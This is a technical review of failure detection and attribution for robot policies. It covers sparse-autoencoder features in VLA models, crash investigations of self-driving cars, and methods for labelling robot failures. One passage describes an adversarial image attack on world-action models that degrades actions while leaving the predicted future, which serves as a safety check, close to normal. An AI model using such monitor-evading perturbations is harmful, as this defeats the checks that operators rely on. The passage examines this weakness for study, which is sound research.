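In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders in a method called MIND. For OpenVLA, they trained each autoencoder on three to four million activation vectors from layer 20, recorded during LIBERO tasks. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which 40 to 50 are active on a typical vector. The training data had no labels for what the robot was doing or whether it succeeded.

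Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active and describing what they have in common. MIND replaces this judgement with a rule. The team wrote a list of concepts in advance, including states such as "bowl grasped" and decisions such as "gripper closing next", and the simulator recorded when each one was true. The rule then compares each feature with each concept:

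- Precision is the share of the feature's activations during which the concept is true. It must be at least 90%.
- Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences during which the feature is active. It must be at least 5%.
- The feature must also have been active at least 50 times.

If several concepts qualify, the feature takes the name of the one with the highest recall. The team then tested the names, unchanged, on new starting positions and on a task held out of the whole procedure. At new starting positions, 15 to 31 features kept their names for decisions and 13 to 28 kept their names for states, depending on the task suite. When the team applied the same rule to OpenVLA's individual neurons and to an untrained copy of the model, no names held up, so the named features reflect something that OpenVLA learned.

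Because of the thresholds, a feature's name is much more informative when the feature is active than when it is inactive. When a feature named "gripper near the bowl" is active, the gripper is very probably near the bowl. But a feature can be given this name even if it is inactive for 95% of the moments when the gripper is near the bowl, so its inactivity is only weak evidence that the gripper is elsewhere.

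### Clamping a feature during a run

The features' names are based on correlation, so they don't show whether the policy acts on those features. To test that, an experimenter can change a feature's strength during a run and watch what the robot does, a method called steering. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, had already steered VLA models using groups of internal directions with meanings such as "higher" or "faster".

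Ahmed and colleagues clamped one feature at a time to 1.5 times its highest value in the training data. They ran OpenVLA on the held-out task and counted how many steps went in the direction given by the feature's name.

| Concept and task suite | No clamp | Named feature clamped | Other features clamped | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move along +x, Spatial | 25% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
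| Move up, Object | 14% | 100% | 13% | 11% |
| Turn, Goal | 14% | 92% | 14% | 18% |
| Move down, Object | 35% | 54% | 20% | 31% |

Clamping raised the share of matching steps from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00 for twelve of the fourteen motion concepts. The two exceptions were both downward movements. Because other features and random directions had little effect, this is good causal evidence that these features can move the arm.

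Clamping the features gives less evidence of what they do in ordinary runs. It sets them higher than any observation in the training data did, so it may not meet Ko's condition that some history of observations could produce the new value. The clamping runs also measured the direction of movement, not whether the task succeeded, a gap that *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) finds in this kind of research generally. These runs were all simulated, but *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports a similar effect on a real arm, where scaling selected features changed how closely the arm approached an object.

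### Features with the opposite effect

On π0.5, clamping features had the opposite effect to what their names predicted. Without a clamp, 36% of steps went along +x. Clamping the feature named for +x lowered this to 6%, while clamping random features raised it to 48%. Clamping a feature loosely associated with −x made every step go along +x, and the robot stopped completing the task. Probes trained with labels also gave the wrong direction, so the autoencoder did not cause the reversal.

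Ahmed and colleagues attribute the inversion to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. One possible mechanism is feedback inside the network, which refines a draft of the action in ten passes. A feature might track how far the draft already goes along +x and trigger a correction toward −x, just as a positive reading on the rail produced a negative command. The team did not test this explanation. The feature's name had a precision above 90% but still implied the wrong sign for its effect.

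Other methods also need separate checks on each model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing some internal activity without making each replacement. The estimates closely matched the effects of real replacements in GR00T N1.7, another VLA model, but not in π0.5, especially in its early layers. In GR00T, words for directions had large estimated effects on the action but barely changed the internal representation, so the size of an internal change is a poor guide to its importance.

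### Splitting an alarm into its contributing features

MIND also monitors its named features for signs of failure. For each feature, it records whether it is active, how often it was active over three recent periods, and how often it switched on or off. A simple model trained on successful and failed runs computes a weighted sum of these numbers as a score. MIND raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames.

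Because the score is a sum, it splits exactly into contributions:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

The bars mark averages over successful runs. If a feature has a weight of 2 and was active in 80% of recent frames instead of the usual 30%, it adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the score. Adding up the contributions of all features with the same name shows which concepts triggered the alarm.

AUROC, a common measure of detection, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On π0.5 in simulation, MIND reached 0.991, based on 77 failures and 88 successes. A monitor that used all the activations, without names, reached 0.988, effectively a tie. MIND caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 3% of the successful runs, compared with 95% and 6% for the other monitor.

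On a real arm, the main version of MIND scored only 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, and chance could explain both. The operator had ended failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, which left little for the monitor to detect. A good score in hindsight also doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) found internal signals that in hindsight separated failures well, but produced 3.32 warnings per clean episode.

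Both the detection result and the list of contributing concepts are correlational. The alarm score can be divided exactly among the concepts, but this doesn't identify what caused the failure. If the gripper misses a bowl, the "bowl grasped" feature raises the score by staying inactive, but it is inactive because of the miss. MIND's alarms on π0.5 typically came 10 steps after the run had gone wrong, so some of the contributing features probably reflect the effects of the failure.

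### A gripper that closes short of a bowl

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the method with a gripper that closes before it reaches a bowl. An observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If the policy had misjudged the bowl as within reach, the feature for "gripper near the bowl" should have been active. Here, the feature for "gripper closing next" is active but the "near" feature is not, so MIND reports an early decision to close.

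The names help because they link an internal quantity to something the simulator can measure, as a module's documentation would. But the diagnosis depends on a feature being inactive, which is weak evidence when the required recall is only 5%. The policy might still represent the bowl as near through other features, or in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which is about a fifth of the variance in one task suite.

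The causal evidence doesn't cover this diagnosis either, because closing the gripper was not among the fourteen motion concepts that the team clamped in OpenVLA. The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would rerun the failed attempt with the closing feature held at zero until the gripper reached the bowl. If the robot then picked up the bowl, the feature's early activity would pass the but-for test. If the gripper still closed early, another feature might have acted as a backup.

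In one recorded failure of this kind, the decision to close accounted for 30% of the evidence behind the alarm. Another 32% came from features that were inactive but are active in every ordinary frame, which is harder to interpret. A language model turns the record into a short note and assigns the failure to a category. It chose the right category for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and a mechanical rule applied to the same records chose correctly for 16.

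Even a perfect score would not have confirmed the early-decision diagnosis, because the categories describe the stage at which the task went wrong. Simulator data show whether the robot grasped the bowl, but not whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position. An experimenter could test whether MIND can tell a perception error from a later one by inserting known faults, as Ziegler and colleagues did with a walking robot's sensors. Shifting the bowl in the camera image would create a perception error, and forcing the gripper to close early would create an error after perception. MIND's explanations for the two should differ.

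### Features tied to particular episodes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) studied the same two policies and found that most features were tied to particular episodes or scenes. They called these features memorized, and called a feature general if it responded to the same kind of event across many episodes. They labelled 30 features by hand for each training dataset and trained a classifier on them to label the rest.

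| Policy and training data | Features classified as memorized |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 99.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (more varied recordings of real robots) | 89.2% |

These percentages are probably too high, as Swann and colleagues acknowledge. For LIBERO, the classifier estimates the probability that a feature is general as

σ(−4.20 + 1.89·o + 1.80·c + 0.52·a − 0.36·r)

Here o is how often the feature switches on per episode, c is the share of episodes in which it appears, a is its strength, r is how long it stays on, and σ converts the sum into a probability. One feature responds to the arm's starting position regardless of the scene and appears in 73% of episodes. Since it switches on only once per episode, its probability is 27%, and the classifier labels it memorized. Even if it appeared in every episode, the probability would be only 37%.

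Ahmed and colleagues blame a different step, averaging all the tokens in a frame into one vector before training. With nearly 800 tokens in a frame, a signal confined to one token shrinks to about 1/800 of its size. Grant, Zhao and Wang, in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, likewise found that processing tokens separately was essential, and that averaging them led to an 88% failure rate. Swann and colleagues tried a version that kept the words of the instruction separate but still averaged each camera image. This version produced fewer than ten general features per layer.

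The disagreement is smaller than it looks, at least for OpenVLA. The 28 to 59 features that kept their names in MIND are 0.2% to 0.4% of each autoencoder's features, while Swann and colleagues classified about 0.45% of theirs as general. MIND's count leaves out any general feature that matches no concept on its list, so the true share may be higher. MIND named thousands of features in π0.5, but the team tested them only on new layouts of the same tasks, and a feature tied to one task could pass that test.

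Swann and colleagues also steered two of the general features, each on three simulated tasks. Strengthening a feature for alignment before a grasp made the arm hover above the object without picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying objects made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Many other features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects. Steering in the last layer of π0.5's vision-language part had no effect, probably because the part that produces actions does not use that layer's output.

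If memorization is as common as these results suggest, some failures may not fit the division into perception errors and decision errors. A policy that replays a remembered movement, as some seemed to do in *LIBERO-VPro*, may not have estimated the target's position at all. In such cases, more varied training data might help more than a better camera or a new decision rule. The lower share of memorized features with DROID would be consistent with this.

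### Hiding parts of the image

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, intervene on the input to find out which parts of an image influence π0.5's actions. They blur a random selection of image patches, record how far the action a changes, and repeat this with 100 selections. The score of a patch is roughly

average of ‖a(blurred image) − a(original image)‖²

over the selections that included it. Blurring several patches at once helps because images can contain backups. If two cameras show the same cup, hiding it from one of them may change nothing, but some random selections hide it from both.

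The team then calculated what share of the most influential patches showed irrelevant things, such as walls, reflections and distracting objects. Across 41 tasks, each run with five random seeds, a higher share of irrelevant patches correlated with a lower success rate (−0.77). The team tried five definitions of "most influential", and this was the strongest correlation.

The blurring is an intervention, so it shows what influences the next action, but the link to task failure is only a correlation. The policy had trained on 18 of the tasks but not on the other 23. Unfamiliar tasks could both make the policy respond more to the background and make it fail for other reasons. This would produce a correlation even if the background caused no failures. Testing the link would require hiding the irrelevant patches throughout a run and seeing whether the robot succeeds. BYOVLA's results on real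 robots come closer to this test, because the system edited such regions during the runs.

### Models that predict the future scene

World-action models offer another place to look for a boundary inside the policy, between the predicted scene and the action. Engineers hope to use the prediction as a safety check and stop the robot if the predicted future looks wrong. Li and colleagues tested whether the two outputs can come apart. Their attack looks for a small change to the camera image that maximises

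(change in the action) − λ·(change in the predicted future)

When λ is zero, the attack does not take the prediction into account. A larger λ favours image changes that leave the prediction unchanged. The table shows success rates on LIBERO for the two models that output predictions.

| Model | Clean images | Random noise | Attack on the action only | Attack that also protects the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
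| Predicts future and action together | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Predicts the future, then the action | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 67.0% |

The drop from 96.5% to 43.1% mentioned earlier came from a third model. That model outputs only actions when it controls a robot, so the result can't show a correct prediction alongside a wrong action.

For the two models in the table, trying to protect the prediction barely weakened the attack, but it didn't protect the prediction much either. In a comparison of the two attacks, the average change in the predicted future fell only 7%, from 14.01 to 13.04. Random noise of the same maximum size caused nearly three quarters of the drop in success, so much of the damage did not depend on separating action from prediction. Still, an engineer who checks only the prediction could miss failures in which the prediction stays fairly close to normal.

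The prediction contains some information about failures. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.23 between the outcome and a score computed from the internal representation of the predicted future. The correlation fell to 0.11 after controlling for the information already in the planned action. This signal is weak even with no attacker present.

*What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026) builds a system whose two parts are connected by an image, which makes a substitution test possible. A world model predicts an image of the future, and a separately trained network infers the action that leads from the current image to that one. The experimenters first give the second network recorded images of the real future, then replace them with predicted ones while keeping its weights fixed. If the actions get worse, the predictions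 are responsible, because nothing else has changed. The result may not carry over to other world-action models, where the part that chooses actions often uses internal features instead of a finished image.

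## Failures in the field and how people assign them to a part

Most of the experiments so far began with a disturbance that someone had chosen. When a robot fails in the field, investigators have to work backwards from the failure, usually using logs and video. Two self-driving car crashes are especially useful examples because published reports trace what each part of the system did in the seconds before and after impact.

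### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs the events from the car's data.

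| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Still or along the next lane, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
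| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hard braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman early, and the system reported no sensor failures, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's past positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. After each change, it therefore treated her as a new object with no history. By default, the system also did not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk, although it could predict such a crossing from the speed of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian.

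This makes it hard to assign the failure to either perception or prediction. A stable, correct label might have led to a correct prediction. But a prediction module that kept the past positions would have had several seconds of movement across the road to work with, whatever the label.

The braking rules mattered too. When the system recognised the emergency, it suppressed hard braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the crash without exceeding 7 m/s². The NTSB's figures allow a rough check of this limit. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 m from the point of impact. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of

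v²/(2a)

to stop. That is 27 m at 7 m/s², but 21 m at 9 m/s², the braking that police considered possible on that road. Immediate full braking might just have stopped the car in time, if the brakes had responded without delay.

Three what-if results bear on the cause:

- Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because the two systems could interfere with each other. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
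- Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.
- The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The actual operator was streaming a television show and looked down for five of the last six seconds.

Both companies were testing their own products, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors. Volvo's result has some independent support. The British organisation Thatcham Research drove a standard car of the same model toward a moving dummy on a test track, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

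Each of the three changes would probably have prevented the crash, so each missing protection passes the but-for test and has a responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's scale. The NTSB's statement of probable cause nevertheless begins with the operator's failure to watch the road. The NTSB also criticised Uber for removing layers of protection and rarely reviewing videos of its operators.

Uber's simulation doesn't settle whether perception or prediction caused the crash. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Running the old software with one of these changes at a time would have been more informative.

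### The Cruise collision of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 m) with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent.

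The taxi had accurately tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision between them. But its planner did not account for that possibility, and the system did not predict that either of them would enter the taxi's lane. Tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent within a second of the first impact. The taxi began to brake only 0.25 seconds before it hit her, which slowed it from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact.

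Exponent also concluded that the taxi might have hit her even if its system had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.78 seconds, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. A system that reacted immediately would have had about two seconds to spare. A human driver probably would not have had that margin, since Exponent says drivers typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

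Three things then combined to make the taxi move again. Just before impact, the lidar sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the collision detector used the wrong position and registered a side impact. The planner's rule for a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane rather than make an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system did not treat the location as a place to stop.

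Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. But the taxi would apparently have stayed where it was if either error had been absent, so the but-for test is no basis for ranking one above the other. A rule that kept the taxi still after any contact with a person would also have prevented the second movement.

Exponent convincingly ruled out one possible cause, the system's trouble classifying the pedestrian. After a collision, the system treats every object that is not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so a correct label would not have changed its response.

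The taxi finally stopped because one of its rear wheels was turning at a different speed from the others, which triggered a degraded state meant for malfunctions. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The wheel-speed alarm led to the right action, but an engineer who relied on it to find the cause would have inspected the wheels.

The evidence is weaker than in the Tempe case. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) noted that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024) studied the crash independently but relied on the same public document, so the study is not a separate check on Exponent's reading of the sensor data.

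### Robotaxi recalls

Recall filings contain less detail, but they cover more recent failures. In June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled software that could drive a vehicle into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. The recall affected 3,871 vehicles, according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software either wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone. The first is a planning error and the second is a perception error. Waymo's update covers both by changing how the software detects construction zones and how it avoids entering them.

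The cause field on the same form is blank, and the form lists the entire automated driving system as the component involved. A filing like this can describe a faulty function without identifying the module at fault.

Sometimes the behaviour suggests which part failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars must have detected the bus at first, which suggests a bad decision about when to leave, but the perception system may have stopped detecting the lights. In another recall, NHTSA (2026) describes cars that could slow down and then drive into standing water. They evidently responded to something, but they may have misjudged the depth, or estimated it correctly and continued anyway.

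### How these failures compare with provoked ones

Much of the trouble in the two crashes came from rules that worked as designed, such as Uber's suppression of braking, and from the way one module used another's output. Neither crash began with the sensor noise or motor faults that many perturbation experiments inject. An experimenter who only added noise to the camera image could miss these weaknesses unless the test also included a person crossing in an unexpected place.

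The attack by Sadeghi and colleagues is probably the closest match to the Cruise collision among the driving experiments. It caused crashes through brief perception lapses at critical moments, although perception was accurate on average. The Cruise taxi also tracked the pedestrian well until shortly before it hit her, and its overall perception score for the drive could have been high.

The Tempe crash also shows how a diagnostic tool tuned on provoked failures might misdiagnose a real one. MoDitector considers only errors in the last half second before a crash. By then, Uber's system had correctly placed the woman in the car's path, but the car was still heading toward her. The tool would probably have attributed the crash to planning alone and missed four seconds of earlier wrong predictions.

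### Labelling robot failures by hand

Official investigators can spend months on one crash, but robotics researchers often have to explain dozens of failures at once, so they sort them into categories. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot that moves around a kitchen and handles objects. A language model planned the subtasks and a VLA model carried them out. The robot failed in 81 of 100 runs.

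For each failure, the team looked for the earliest uncorrected error that kept the robot from completing the task. An error did not count if the robot recovered from it within its next three attempts. An AI model examined each run three times and suggested labels, which human reviewers then checked against the video, the planner's history and the simulator's data.

| Primary failure | Runs | Share |
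|---|---|---|
| Task planning | 17 | 21.0% |
| Navigation and position of the base | 21 | 25.9% |
| Manipulation | 43 | 53.1% |

These categories are stages of the task, not parts of the controller. The same VLA model handles navigation and manipulation, so 79% of the failures occurred while one network was in control. Perception has no category of its own, so if the robot misjudges an object's position and closes its gripper beside it, that counts as a manipulation failure.

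To test the labels, three reviewers independently assigned 30 of the failures to the three categories, and all three agreed on 26. Agreement can arise by chance, especially when one category is common, so Wang and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of reviewer pairs that agree, and Pₑ is the share expected if reviewers assigned labels at random but used each category as often as they did. If two reviewers agreed in each of the four disputed cases, P is (26 + 4/3)/30, or 0.91. With Pₑ at about 0.38, κ is 0.86, the value the team reports. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

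In a second test, three reviewers sorted 30 runs into 11 finer categories, such as a missed grasp or a badly placed object, without knowing which version of the robot they were judging. All three agreed on 24 runs (κ = 0.79), and the majority label matched the original label on 27. With only 30 runs, the true match rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 98%.

High agreement shows that people can apply the scheme consistently, which is necessary for comparing two sets of labels, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct. Suppose a badly calibrated camera makes the arm miss every cup by 3 cm. All the reviewers would see an empty gripper and choose "missed grasp", but a better gripper would not help. To test correctness, the team would need failures with a known cause, such as those produced by deliberately inserted faults.

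The rule about the earliest uncorrected error is also a convention for choosing one label when several stages share responsibility. If the robot stops too far from a counter and then fails to reach a cup, the label is navigation, even if a better arm movement could have reached the cup from there. The but-for test might identify both errors as causes, but each run receives only one primary label. Failures that involve several stages therefore tend to be assigned to the early ones, which can hide weaknesses in later stages.

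### Labelling by rule

A program can replace the reviewers if the simulator records enough. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder et al., 2026) did this for ten kitchen tasks in which the robot first has to find something out, such as which drawer holds an object. General-purpose AI models controlled the robot directly, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 23% of its runs.

The program labels each unmet requirement separately. If two objects are missing from a tray, one because the robot never looked for it and one because the robot dropped it, each label counts for half of that run's failure. To choose a label, the program traces the events that led to the final state and applies the first matching rule in a fixed list.

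| Label | Meaning | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The robot never obtained the information it needed | 43% | 43% | 46% |
| Wrong decision | The information was visible, but the model misused or ignored it | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| Execution failure | The action was appropriate, but the robot carried it out badly | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| Side effect | The action worked but disturbed something important | 13% | 7% | 12% |

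The shares are based on 384, 431 and 439 failed runs, respectively. When Liu and colleagues weighted the failures in other ways, no share changed by more than 7 percentage points, and missing evidence remained the largest category.

A program classifies a given failure the same way every time, which removes disagreement between reviewers, but its rules still contain judgements. In most tasks, the program counts an object as seen if at least 150 of its pixels (about a 12-by-12 patch of a 512-by-512 image) appear in one sufficiently bright image. This test shows that information about the object reached the model, but not that the model recognised the object. If the model misreads a visible label on a mug, the program records a wrong decision, although many engineers would call that a perception error.

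The boundaries between labels also depend on conventions. A robot that never tries to open a drawer lacks the same information as one that pulls the drawer but doesn't open it far enough to see inside, yet the first failure is labeled missing evidence and the second execution. For side effects, the team acknowledges that it cannot tell from its data whether a model failed to predict the damage or moved clumsily.

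One experiment does provide evidence that the labels are correct. In some tasks, the team compared runs in which every object was visible at the start with runs in which one was out of view or covered. Hiding objects added about 0.3 missing-evidence failures per run, hardly changed the number of wrong decisions, and did not increase the combined number of execution failures and side effects. Because missing-evidence failures rose as expected after a known change, this is better evidence that the label is correct than agreement alone. The other three labels have not had an equivalent test.

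The benchmark also shows that a skill can look worse when tested alone than in ordinary use. The three models succeeded in 30% to 60% of trials when they only had to open drawers and cabinets, but in two of the full search tasks they opened 75% to 90% of the target compartments they tried. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had already adapted to the robot's controls by then. The models also chose which compartments to try, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, an engineer who relied on the isolated test might have repaired a skill that was not causing most of the failures.

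### Frequencies and missing comparisons

Experiments can show that a fault is able to cause a failure, but finding out how often the fault occurs in use takes field data. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode over about a year and a half. In 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, and in eight another vehicle sideswiped it. The test car struck something in only two. Someone who set priorities from an adversarial search for collisions with objects ahead could have overlooked the most common kind of crash.

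Field measurements can also keep experiments realistic, as the recorded errors of ANYmal's state estimator did for the three-degree tilt test. But field figures have to be interpreted carefully. For example, the 3,871 vehicles in Waymo's construction-zone recall were included because they had the affected software, whether or not they had driven into a construction zone.

In Uber's 25 rear-end crashes, the test cars may have braked for hazards that did not exist, which would point to perception or planning, or the drivers behind may not have been paying attention. We cannot tell from the count whether a crash would still have happened if the test car had driven differently. The NTSB could address that question for the Tempe crash only because Volvo, Uber and Thatcham tested alternatives to what was recorded.

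Failure records also lack a comparison with successful runs. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Classifications may have changed back and forth on many of those trips without harm. To estimate how much such changes raise the risk of a crash, an investigator would need to know how often they occurred on trips that ended safely.

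## Whether knowing the responsible part leads to better repairs

A diagnosis is useful if it leads to a better repair than an engineer would have made without it. Showing this requires repairing the same robot with correct diagnoses, with wrong ones and with none. Few studies make that comparison. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full test, using a method for robot arms called GTP-FA.

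### Rerunning a task from the same grasp

GTP-FA divides the controller into a grasp module, which chooses where and how the gripper holds an object, and a policy, which then does the rest of the task without changing the grip. Failures are still hard to trace to one part. If the gripper holds a hook by its curved end, the hook can't catch the cube it is supposed to pull, and the policy appears to have moved the hook badly.

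To separate the two parts, the team keeps the grasp fixed and runs the rest of the task 100 times, changing only the random seed or adding small perturbations. It then labels the failures by these rules:

- If the gripper covers a part of the object that the task needs, or otherwise makes a step impossible, the label is "wrong grasp". The team checks this first.
- If at least 80% of the reruns succeed, the task is usually possible from this grasp, so the label is "planning".
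- If at most 20% succeed and the object slips or drops, the label is "unstable grasp".

The team discards cases between the two limits or gives them a less certain label. In one test, the final success rate fell from 80.7% to 59.3% when the team removed this gap by setting both limits to 45%.

The reruns never try a different grasp, so they don't show whether one would have prevented the failure. Suppose the task fails 15% of the time from one grasp and 1% of the time from the others. The rules would label those failures "planning", since 85% of the reruns succeed. But if the robot picks its grasps at random, Tian and Pearl's formula gives a probability of at least 93% that the grasp was necessary for any one of these failures:

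(0.15 − 0.01)/0.15 ≈ 0.93

The labels also depend on how good the policy already is. If a policy fails every time from a sound grasp and nothing slips, none of the three rules applies, although the policy is clearly at fault. Xu and colleagues use the labels to decide which part to train, and don't claim that the labels identify true causes.

### How the label steers training

A small network learns from the labelled failures, so that it can diagnose a single run without 100 reruns. It is less reliable for unfamiliar grasps, so the method also consults the labels of the 25 most similar grasps it has seen. For each failure, the result is a probability for each label, which the method adds up into a weight for each side:

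w_grasp = p(wrong grasp) + p(unstable grasp)

w_policy = p(planning)

Suppose the probabilities are 10%, 60% and 30%. The failure then counts for only 30% of its normal weight in the policy's training. The 60% goes to a separate predictor of slipping, which changes how the grasp module scores its options:

score = original score + λ·(fit with the task) − β·(predicted risk of slipping)

The numbers λ and β set the strength of each term. A vision-language model supplies the middle term by marking which parts of the object the robot should hold or avoid.

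The policy also trains more on grasps that seem sound but from which it tends to fail. After the first round, 20% of its training runs start from a set of up to 200 of these grasps. Policies that learn from recordings train more often on the matching recordings instead.

### Results for five learners

Xu and colleagues tested the method with five learners on eight simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and pulling a cube with a hook. PPO and SAC learn by trial and error in the simulator, while behaviour cloning, Diffusion Policy and π0.5 learn from recorded demonstrations. The table shows the average change in success rate from the original policy, in percentage points.

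| Learner | Policy side only | Grasp side only | Both sides, no attribution | Both sides, with attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −28.1 | −38.7 | −6.0 | +31.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | −9.4 | −9.9 | +23.9 | +54.1 |
| Diffusion Policy | +8.9 | −4.7 | +18.2 | +25.7 |
| SAC | −54.6 | −54.5 | −8.1 | +7.9 |
| π0.5 | −25.2 | −45.9 | +5.6 | +19.5 |

Every learner did best with attribution. Its advantage over training both sides without attribution ranged from 7.5 points for Diffusion Policy to 37.5 points for PPO.

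The PPO results probably contain a copying error. In all three settings without attribution, the success rates for picking up a cube and for pulling one are identical to the decimal. If one set of rates is wrong, the true average change from training both sides without attribution could be anywhere from −6.8 to +5.7 points, but attribution would still have added at least 25 points. SAC's gain depends heavily on one task, cube stacking, where success rose from 14.3% to 53.6%. On the other seven tasks, success rose by an average of only 3.4 points.

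### Why repairing one side made things worse

SAC's success rate fell from 72% to about 18% when the team updated either side alone. Xu and colleagues attribute the policy-side drop to contaminated training data. If a bad grasp makes a run fail, the policy learns to avoid movements that were correct.

That can't explain the losses from updating only the grasp side, where the policy did not learn from those failures. π0.5 fell from 89.3% to zero at stacking cubes, probably because the new grasps put the policy in starting positions its training had never covered. Correcting one of the two cancelling biases on the rail did similar harm.

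An engineer could therefore diagnose a bad grasp correctly, improve the grasp module, and end up with a worse robot. The engineer might then wrongly conclude that the diagnosis was mistaken.

### How much of the gain comes from correct labels

GTP-FA adds a slip predictor, new training weights and extra practice, any of which might help even if the labels are poor. Xu and colleagues therefore ran controls on two of the tasks, stacking a cube and pushing a cube with a peg, with the same training budget each time.

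| Training | Success, PPO | Success, behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 31.8% | 23.0% |
| Both sides, no attribution | 51.6% | 24.4% |
| Shuffled labels | 24.0% | 16.1% |
| Extra practice on randomly chosen hard cases | 53.7% | 43.9% |
| No extra practice | 66.3% | 46.8% |
| Full method | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Reference labels from the simulator's records | 80.4% | 72.0% |

The most informative control used shuffled labels. The team kept the number of labels of each kind and their confidence, but attached them to the wrong runs. Both learners ended up worse than the original policy, so the rest of the method can't produce the gain without correct labels.

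The gap of about 50 points between shuffled and correct labels overstates the value of attribution, though, because wrong labels also do harm. Training both sides without attribution is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, attribution accounts for 25 points of PPO's 45-point gain and 42 of behaviour cloning's 44. Behaviour cloning's share is unusually high because training without attribution barely helped it on these two tasks. Across all eight tasks, attribution accounts for 56% of behaviour cloning's gain, 71% of π0.5's and 29% of Diffusion Policy's. SAC had no gain without attribution.

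These shares are approximate because the full method differs from the baseline in several components that depend on one another. Removing only the slip predictor cut success to 24.5% for PPO and 10.9% for behaviour cloning, so the losses from removing each component add up to more than the total gain.

The reference labels came from the simulator's records and a separate set of rules. Using these labels to guide repairs raised success by only another 4 to 5 points, so a more accurate diagnosis would probably add little on these tasks.

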